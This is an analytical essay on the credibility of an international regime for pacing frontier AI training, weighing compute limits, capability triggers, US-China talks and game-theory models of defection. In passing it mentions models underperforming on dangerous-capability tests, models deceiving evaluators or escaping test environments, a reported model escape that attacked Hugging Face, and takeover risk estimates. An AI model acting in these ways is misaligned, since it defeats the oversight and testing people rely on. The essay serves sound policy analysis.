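# Can a shared regime for governing frontier AI training stay credible when its members accept different levels of risk?

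## What a training regime would bind, and what makes it credible

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build these systems by training them. Training uses many thousands of specialised chips to run a very large number of computing operations over text, images and other data, adjusting the model's internal parameters until they produce useful behaviour. A training regime would set common limits, triggers and oversight duties for that work and provide a way to check and enforce them. Its purpose would be to lower the chance of a catastrophe, such as an AI system that its makers can no longer control, or one that helps someone build a biological weapon.

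In 2026 people inside the industry began to ask for something like this. According to IFP, a policy institute in Washington, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies called on the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading developer, joined them in September. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and that safety measures need time to keep up. He thinks calls for a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because people could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones of that time. By "pacing" he means holding development to the speed at which safety measures advance, rather than halting training. Racing means developing at full speed.

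### What a regime could restrict

Computing power is the easiest thing to write into an agreement, largely because inspectors can count chips. A compute threshold sets a limit, or triggers a duty, at some total number of operations (FLOP) in a training run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) study such a limit at length but acknowledge that it is a substitute for assessing safety directly. They suggest that states might ideally approve each project based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, but the science of AI safety is too immature for anyone to know what a good one looks like. A compute limit also becomes less effective as better algorithms extract more ability from the same number of operations, and developers can spread one run over many small data centres.

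A capability trigger is a duty that applies once a model shows a specified dangerous ability. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out an early version in which developers test their models and, when a test finds a dangerous ability, all pause the related work, study the ability, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Amodei now favours a legal version of this over compute caps. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants an expert agency to set capability thresholds and to block the training or deployment of models that pass them without matching gains in safety, though he proposes no values. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports a variant from OpenAI's leaders, who would limit how far a system's intelligence may exceed that of humans and require safeguards before each successive step. A trigger tracks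 the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but it depends on how good the tests are, and a developer who wants to avoid the trigger has a reason to make a model do badly on them.

A regime could also forbid training unless outsiders are watching. Amodei's September plan would place evaluators inside each company, modeled on bank supervisors, with access much like an employee's. Most other limits depend on someone being able to see whether the company keeps them, although outside access does not itself limit speed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such access. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the access has been narrower in practice than promised, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect.

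Finally, a regime could limit the overall pace of progress. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed set of options. One would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Another would bar a company from using a model in AI research until some months after the model finished training. Even those who agree on this kind of limit differ almost twentyfold on how long the wait should be: Anthropic is trying out 14 days on itself, Amodei would have the law require 60 to 90 days to begin with, and the AI Futures Project suggests nine months.

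The same group prefers a ceiling on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the probability that a company's operations will lead to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1 percent a month. This rewards whatever lowers the risk, including safer methods that cost more, and permits fast progress where it is safe. But it depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies will pressure them, and a government could use them to punish a firm it dislikes. Danger is hard to audit directly, and the quantities that auditors can check easily are imperfect proxies for it, so every proposal sacrifices some accuracy or some ease of auditing.

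### Who would be bound

Developers can quickly agree among themselves, but they cannot compel each other, and a pact between competitors to slow down may break competition law. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. The closest the United States has to an industry-wide agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026. It is voluntary, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies do not have to publish their audit results.

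National law can compel AI developers to comply. California and New York have passed laws that, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises them, require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results. These laws require disclosure but do not limit what a company may train. A national government could go further without foreign agreement, but its law would not bind developers abroad. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies halted, Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up. Slowing development in one country would therefore gain perhaps a year, while an international agreement might gain several years, or even decades.

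As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on frontier training exists. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes a call by 22 leaders for a UN-backed institution, but the call is not binding, and neither the United States nor China signed it. A later French-led declaration is also voluntary, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. The United States and China have agreed to talk, and their presidents reached an understanding about human control of military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes it.

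### The two conditions of credibility

No court or police force can make a great power comply with an agreement between states, so the agreement has to hold because of what its members want and what they believe about each other. A commitment to limit training is credible if each party will either prefer keeping the limit to breaking it at every later date or be unable to break it, and the other parties believe this.

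Most of the difficulty comes from requiring that states prefer restraint "at every later date." A state may sincerely prefer restraint when it signs, when one more training run would bring a modest improvement, but stop preferring it three years later, when the same breach might bring a lasting military or commercial lead.

Either condition can fail without the other. A government might fully intend to respect a compute threshold but refuse to let inspectors into its data centres. It would meet the first condition but not the second, and rivals who doubt it will prepare to race, which gives the government a reason to reconsider. A member might also remain trusted after its interests have quietly changed, in which case the agreement looks healthy until the breach is discovered. Verification, which Scher and Thiergart define as a means of giving one party more confidence that another is following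 the rules, directly affects beliefs. It also affects preferences, because a member gains less from a breach that others will notice.

The White House Accord does poorly against this standard. The author of Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* has experience at CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investments for security risks and negotiates binding conditions with companies. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The author objects that the accord compels nothing and leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. That seems right, but a pledge without penalties can still be useful. If the signatories already wanted to slow down and were only waiting to learn whether the others would, public signatures might give them some evidence. Whether they do depends on what kind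 of strategic game the signatories are in.

### Four disagreements that look like one

When one government wants a strict limit and another wants a loose one, they may disagree about any of four things. A *risk estimate* is how probable a party thinks a catastrophe is. *Risk tolerance* is how high a probability of catastrophe it will accept for a given gain. The *expected benefit* of advanced AI is how large the party thinks that gain would be. The *fear of a rival* getting there first is its worry about what will happen if it holds back and somebody else does not.

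Public argument usually doesn't separate these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and in the same sentence he cites a fear of rivals (authoritarian states must not build AI first), an expected benefit (which he considers great) and a risk estimate (he believes safe AI is possible). He does not say there how much remaining risk he would accept. This reasonably irritates thezvi, because a reader cannot tell which reason is decisive. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. A yes would mean that the fear of rivals was decisive, and a no would mean that the other reasons were enough by themselves.

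A hypothetical example shows the difference between the first two. Three states, A, B and C, must choose whether to cap everyone's training runs at small, medium or large. They expect the same benefits and face no outside rival. Each wants the highest cap whose risk it can accept.

| State | Highest risk it accepts | Its estimate: small run | Its estimate: medium run | Its estimate: large run | Limit it wants |
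|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Small |
| B | 2% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Medium |
| C | 2% | 0.4% | 4% | 20% | Small |

A and B estimate the risk identically, but B wants a looser limit because it tolerates more risk. C tolerates as much risk as B but wants a stricter limit because it thinks each run is four times as dangerous. A and C would willingly sign the same treaty. But if new research later persuades C that B's estimates were right, C will want the same medium limit as B, while A, who already believed those estimates, will have no reason to move. Good news about risk can therefore split a coalition even when every member acts in good faith.

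Changes in the other two quantities can alter a member's decision just as easily. If B comes to think that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, as Amodei does, it might accept the large run without changing its risk estimate or how it trades risk against gain. If A, the most cautious of the three, becomes convinced that a state outside the treaty will carry out the large run regardless, its own restraint would no longer keep the risk at 0.1 percent, and it may decide to go ahead too.

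The AI Futures Project's proposed risk ceiling of 1 percent a month shows how fear of rivals affects real proposals. The group calls this figure enormously high compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It is very worried about AI but accepts a permissive ceiling because it doubts that one country alone can achieve a lower one. For illustration, it supposes a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed, and about 40 percent under a domestic regime that still keeps the United States ahead of China. Three companies, each running a 1 percent risk every month, would reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about seventeen months.

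### Payoffs, equilibria and two different games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *payoff* is a number for how much a party values an outcome, all things considered, so it already includes the four quantities above. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party would gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium may not be good for any of them.

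Two parties each choose whether to pace or race. The table gives one party's payoffs in two versions of this situation, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| This party's choice | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 2 | 1 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each party does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and trust does not help, because a party sure of the other's restraint would race to take advantage of it.

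The *assurance game* changes only the payoff for racing alone, which is now 2, perhaps because the party takes seriously the chance that its own rushed system ends in disaster. Each party now does best by matching what the other does. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and the parties could get stuck in mutual racing, the worse one, through suspicion alone. With these numbers, a party should pace if it thinks the other more likely than not to pace. Someone who wants a pause only if everyone joins has these preferences. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line for AI agents that deal with one another. It calls a failure to cooperate miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ.

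The two conditions of credibility matter to different degrees in the two games. Parties in an assurance game already prefer mutual restraint but doubt that the others will hold back, so inspections, or even a well-timed public signature, may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, something has to change the payoffs first. The mixed case is harder, because a cautious party assigns a payoff of 2 to an outcome that a risk-tolerant party values at 4. The risk-tolerant party will race whatever the other does. The cautious party can work this out and so races too, which means that one risk-tolerant member is enough to rule out mutual restraint as an equilibrium.

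This assumes that the parties choose only once. If they choose again every year, a party that breaks the agreement gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and, if the other responds by racing from then on, loses 2 in each year after that (1 instead of 3). Whether breaking the agreement is worthwhile depends on *discounting*, which means counting later payoffs for less than present ones. If a party counts each year at nine-tenths of the one before, the later losses total 18, and it keeps the agreement. If it counts each year at only a quarter of the one before, they total about 0.7, so it defects. The AI Futures Project sees some hope in repetition. It suggests that if companies came to trust a common set of risk assessments, they could de-escalate step by step, though any one of them could send the rest back to racing. The discount also has to reflect the chance that there will be no later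 rounds. A party that thinks one secret training run could settle the race for good will give later years little weight, however patient it is.

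## How far governments and developers differ on acceptable risk

States A, B and C in the example above each had a known risk tolerance and risk estimate. No real government is known to have published either number for frontier AI, so outsiders have to infer both from what leaders say, what they sign and what their laws require. In 2026 the American, Chinese and European governments agreed more about which dangers to worry about than about whether anyone should slow down because of them.

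### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

After hosting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His reason was rivalry with China. He put the American lead at one to two years and intended to keep it. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit he had written that he wanted AI left "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

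Trump repeated the point in November at the Shenzhen summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. In the speech, quoted in Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI. He also called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need careful management. This suggests that he thinks the risk is low, expects a large benefit, or both, but he did not say how large a chance of disaster he would accept.

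Xi sounds more cautious. He said at the White House that AI development must always stay under human control, and he said much the same in Shenzhen. But a government can say this while developing AI at almost any speed, and an opinion piece in The Brussels Times (2026) points out that Xi did not agree to slow down either. The two presidents disagree more openly about who should write the rules. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set them, while the United States rejected regulation through international bodies. China launched the organisation in July 2026, with a focus on open-source models and poorer countries.

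China's technical documents are more informative than its speeches. A national standards committee, TC260, has released an AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that it lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and that it asks developers to validate safety during training. Amodei worries about the same dangers. The framework is only guidance, while the binding Chinese rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Those rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, and can require a security assessment before launch. A model that a laboratory kept for its own research would presumably escape most of them, although internal use is what the people calling for pacing fear.

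EU law comes closest to regulating the makers of frontier models directly. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". Its maker must test it, assess and reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act does not cap training, and even the EU, the strictest of the three legal systems, has no official figure for acceptable risk. The accompanying code of practice leaves each developer to define and justify the level it accepts.

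Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed pacing in September. Europe gave up little by doing so, because it has few frontier developers to slow down. The Brussels Times describes the EU as regulating products it does not make and having no part in discussions about pacing.

### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

The American and Chinese governments did not jointly announce their first agreement. After Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesman said the presidents had agreed on a dialogue about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Soon afterwards, the Washington think tank CSIS noted that the United States had issued no similar statement (*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*).

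By September the American and Chinese accounts matched. Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, held a first session on the risks and benefits of AI that week, which China's Commerce Ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The presidents then endorsed the dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House text in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) is nearly the same as the Chinese text in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), except that it uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both texts describe an exchange of views, and neither mentions a limit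 on training.

The channel still needs a definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist who spoke to VOA, thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion that damaged nothing would count under Triolo's description but not Chan's. Deciding whether to report such an intrusion would make the two governments compare how seriously they take near misses.

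Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and that the two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel was still not operational days before the meeting. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the governments were relying mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

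Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. Bloomberg's report, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, found no major breakthrough and no American account of the talks yet. The American side is known only from remarks to the press. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* notes that Trump reportedly told Fox News both leaders wanted regulation. The next day he announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details on what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

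A president can reject global rules and still want a bilateral deal, so these remarks do not strictly contradict the APEC speech. But they do depart from his position in September, when he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

Bessent added the understanding about military decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second statement would allow much that the first forbids. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding concerns how armies use AI systems and would not restrict how companies train them.

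UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the dialogue's next session would take place on 27 November. The table shows each item's status afterwards.

| Item | Who announced it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments | One session held in September; no public result known from the session planned for 27 November |
| Incident channel | Both governments | Not operational in mid-November; no launch known since |
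| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent, as an expectation | No public result known |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, after Shenzhen | No explanation of how it would work |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, after Shenzhen | No content, date or method |

Trump and Xi's next opportunity to talk is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026) lists the summit's main topics as deregulation, energy security and new technologies, and the two leaders also have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle. Chan, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

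### Where developers draw the line

Developers have put more in writing about acceptable risk than governments have. Most of the large ones publish a safety framework, which lists the abilities the company regards as dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. Companies revise these documents often, and sometimes loosen them, so each wording below is accurate only as of its date.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree fairly closely on how bad an outcome must be for their safety frameworks to cover it. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, gave almost the same figures. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a much lower threshold, counting a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously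 injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

The companies differ more in what they promise to do. OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous ability. At "High", the company must have safeguards before it releases the model. At "Critical", it also needs them during development, but it may continue developing the model. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 has a harsher response but a narrower trigger. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it found no way to reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that only matched what rivals already offered might never qualify. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", and an internal body decides whether the case for releasing a model that reaches one is good enough.

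None of these companies gives a probability. A framework can specify the ability and the size of the harm in detail and still require only that safeguards reduce the risk "sufficiently" or to an "acceptable" level, which leaves the company's risk tolerance unstated. Two developers could adopt identical thresholds even if one would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of severe harm and the other would accept no more than 1 in 100,000.

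In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI came closer to stating a numerical risk limit. It said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted requests and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty. Nobody, however, has a reliable way to convert these test failure rates into a chance of catastrophe. A limit like the AI Futures Project's 1 percent monthly ceiling would make developers comparable, but that ceiling came from outside the companies.

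### How widely risk estimates spread

Risk estimates are easier to compare because researchers have surveyed people about them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The share who gave at least 10 percent ranged from 38 to 51 percent depending on how the question was worded, which makes the estimates less reliable. Most of those invited did not answer, and the survey dates from 2023, before the systems that prompted the current debate.

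In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, answered the same questions. They exchanged arguments for months and had incentives to persuade one another. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. The gap is eightfold, twice the one between B and C in the example. A regime therefore can't count on shared information to bring its members' estimates together.

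These are individual opinions, mostly from people in Western countries, and no comparable figures exist for the officials who would negotiate a treaty. Public surveys mostly measure other attitudes. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, reproduced in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and the question was about expected benefit, so someone could answer yes while thinking a catastrophe quite likely. The Brussels Times cites a poll in which roughly two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres, and links the opposition to electricity bills. Voters who want fewer data centres might support a training limit for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, and might stop supporting it if electricity became cheap.

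### Interest and rivalry in the pacing dispute

Amodei's call to pace frontier development quickly won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg resisted it, as did Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned in November. The Brussels Times describes the divide as "commercial as much as philosophical", so the executives' positions may reflect business interests as well as their tolerance for risk.

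It argues that American laboratories need high revenue to justify their planned stock market listings, while cheaper Chinese models are taking their customers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, American models' share fell from around 70 percent to nearer 30 percent in a year. A slowdown confined to the United States would put its laboratories at a disadvantage, but one that also bound China would preserve their lead. Huang's position has an equally plain commercial explanation, since less training means fewer chips sold.

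Zhao gives a good reason not to read too much into financial motives. A company short of money may want to postpone expensive training, but it may also need to release products faster to impress investors. Financial pressure can therefore explain either support for pacing or opposition to it, so it doesn't show which executives are sincere. The Brussels Times itself accepts that the safety concerns are real, and cites an OpenAI test in which a model escaped its environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A proposal can also reduce risk while protecting the companies that make it. For a regime, it matters more whether the terms would place any burden on the leaders. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before using a new model in research does place a burden on the company, though a small one.

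Chinese officials have a similar suspicion about the United States as a whole. Amodei combines pacing with tighter chip controls and measures against copying American models, to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". When Reuters asked about this on 14 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Zhao reads the ministry's reply as a response to the framing rather than a position on any particular way of pacing. That seems right, so the reply is very little evidence of China's risk tolerance. Even a very cautious government would refuse a deal if it expected the deal to keep it in second place for good. China also has less reason to accept a ceiling now if, as The Brussels Times argues, it is narrowing the gap in models and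 adding generating capacity much faster than the United States.

A clearer test would be to offer China the pacing without the measures that preserve the American lead. If China still refused, fear of being locked into second place could not explain the refusal, and a low estimate of the risk or a high tolerance for it would become more likely explanations.

The same goes for the United States. Trump says he won't slow down because China would catch up, which leaves open whether he would slow down if China verifiably did too. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead has given him more room to approve the talks. If so, his position depends at least partly on fear of China.

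It is harder to tell how much risk Bessent would accept. He regards the lead of American laboratories as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Someone who believes this thinks slowing down would increase the danger, so a lower tolerance for risk gives them more reason to race. A looser training limit might satisfy a risk-tolerant member, but it would not address the objection of a government that shares Bessent's view. That government would need evidence that Chinese developers were slowing down too.

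## When defecting pays: the effect of risk tolerance on a single decision

Suppose two governments have signed a training limit, each believes the other is keeping it, and one considers breaking it in secret. A head start might let it win the race, but the other government will eventually notice and start racing too, and the race might end in catastrophe for both. A government that expects to deal with the same rival for many years has further reasons to comply, but its attitude to risk matters a great deal even in a single decision.

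### The break-even point for two blocs

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study this decision for an agreement that tamper-resistant devices on AI chips would help to verify. They give mutual compliance a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0. Losing the race also counts as 0. Call the value of winning U, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe q, and the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe w. A defector can expect U × (1 − q) × w, so a member does better to comply if

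U(1 − q)w < 1.

Aarne and Petrie use illustrative values of 1.5 for U and 0.1 for q. The agreement is then stable if w is below 0.74, so a member would need odds of almost three to one in its favour before defecting made sense. Between equal rivals, w would be close to 0.5 if the other side noticed the breach quickly, and higher if it noticed late. They think good verification could plausibly keep w below 0.74.

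Setting U at 1.5 is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put victory at 2 to 10 times its present position, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. Raising U to 2 lowers the limit on w from 0.74 to 0.56. For q, the paper starts from the 5 percent median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and raises it because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than the average future. Keeping q at 5 percent would lower the limit from 0.74 to 0.70.

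They concede that counting defeat as no better than extinction is unrealistic, since a state would presumably prefer defeat by other people to destruction by AI. A defector that expects to survive losing has less to fear from defecting, so the limit they give is probably too generous.

### One agreement, three estimates

The following values are invented, and differ from Aarne and Petrie's only in making defeat survivable. Compliance is worth 1, winning 1.5, losing 0.5 and catastrophe 0. If there is no catastrophe, a defector gets 1.5 with probability w and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.5 + w. A member should therefore comply if

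(1 − q)(0.5 + w) < 1.

| Member's estimate of q | It complies if w is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.75 |
| 40% | Any value |

If detection is slow enough to give whoever defects first a 65 percent chance of winning, the first member defects and the second and third comply. The agreement survives only if w stays below 0.55 for everyone. The member least worried about catastrophe sets this limit, so making the third member even more worried would not help the agreement survive.

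When q is low, detection has to be fast enough to remove almost the whole head start. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Using these estimates as q gives limits of 0.53 and 0.50. However, the forecasters were not asked about an uncontrolled race, and a race could end in catastrophes short of extinction, so their q for this decision might be higher.

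The result in the last row of the table may not hold if the defector has a very large lead, because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, it could use some of that lead to improve safety. With q at 40 percent and w at 0.95, the third member can expect only 0.87 from defecting. If it slowed down enough to halve q, and w fell to 0.85, it could expect 1.08 and would defect.

People also disagree about w. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "breakout" from an agreement would be too easy, because a few months' lead could become permanent. That implies a w close to 1. In the example, a member with a w of 0.95 would comply only if it put q above 31 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a lead would be so decisive. A rival that sees itself falling behind can sabotage a data centre. It can also steal a finished model, and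 they judge that leading companies are far from able to stop a well-resourced state from doing so. These are good reasons to expect a lower w, although sabotage might start a war.

### How bad a catastrophe would be

The three members above differ only in their risk estimates. A member's risk tolerance is reflected in the values it assigns to the outcomes, above all to catastrophe.

Suppose two members both put q at 10 percent and w at 0.7. One gives catastrophe a value of 0, as before. The other gives it −5, perhaps because it counts the loss of all future generations. The first would defect at up to a 17 percent chance of catastrophe, and the second only at up to about 3 percent. The first therefore defects and the second complies. Since they already agree on the probability, sharing research on it would not lead them to the same decision.

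A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reduces the question to the ratio of how bad a catastrophe would be to how good winning would be. It assumes that a party building superintelligence alone is certain to get there first, so w is 1. Building alone is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below a cut-off set by that ratio. The cut-off is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. When the chance of catastrophe is above the cut-off, the parties are in an assurance game.

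By this measure, Aarne and Petrie's values imply a fairly high tolerance for risk. Winning adds 0.5 to a member's position and catastrophe takes away 1, so catastrophe is only twice as bad as winning is good, and the cut-off is one in three. A ratio of nine, which the essay's author considers conservative, would lower the cut-off to the 10 percent they already assume. A reader replied that an individual leader might see it differently, because superintelligence could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Leaders may therefore be more risk-tolerant than the states they lead.

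Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also see the race as a problem of trust. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to be extremely dangerous, since rivals might go to war to prevent that advantage and the winner might lose control of the superintelligence. On this view, the military advantage that usually motivates racing is also a reason to want mutual restraint.

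### Leaders, laggards and four strategic worlds

So far every member has had the same chance of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one of two states start ahead. Each chooses to race or to pause. Pausing only slows a state down, so one state wins even if both pause, and a state that wins while pausing wins safely. A state that wins while racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure they base on expert surveys. A safe victory is worth 1, and in a catastrophe both states lose C. C and the gap between the states determine which of four "strategic worlds" they end up in.

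| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the value of C at which each state switches from racing to pausing. The figures below assume that the winner takes everything and that the states are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires. On the model's scale, a state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15, so a laggard that is 0.2 behind can nearly catch up.

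| The state pauses | Equal states | Leader, 0.2 ahead | Laggard, 0.2 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| if the other pauses | C above 1.6 | Any C | C above 3.6 |
| even if the other races | C above 8.9 | C above 1.4 | C above 16.4 |

If C is 3 for both states and they are equal, they are in the Trust world, where each will pause if it expects the other to. A gap of 0.2 moves them to Subversion. The leader will probably win anyway, so it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 percent chance if it races alone, and it judges the extra chance worth the danger. If C rises to 4, the laggard pauses too, and they reach Safe Harmony. Equal states with a C of 1 would be in Preemption.

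A smaller advantage for the winner or more uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built makes pausing attractive at a lower C. If the uncertainty doubles, equal states with a C of 3 will pause even against a racing rival. The boundaries are therefore only rough guides.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the world's estimate of C, the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, is rising. They cite opinion polls, public statements by scientists and the founding of government safety institutes. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because governments that have become more afraid of superintelligence may also have come to want it more.

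The model uses the same C for both states, with differing beliefs left to future work, but each state's switching points depend only on its own C, so the two can be given different values. If two equal states have C values of 3 and 1, the state with a C of 1 races whatever the other does, and the other races in response. When the gap between the states is 0.2, a leader with a C of 1.5 pauses, while a laggard needs a C of almost 4 to do so. An agreement of this kind could therefore survive a risk-tolerant leader more easily than a risk-tolerant laggard.

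Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain what they chose. Governments have more time to think and far more to lose than players in an experiment, so this evidence supports the direction of the effect but is of little use for estimating its size.

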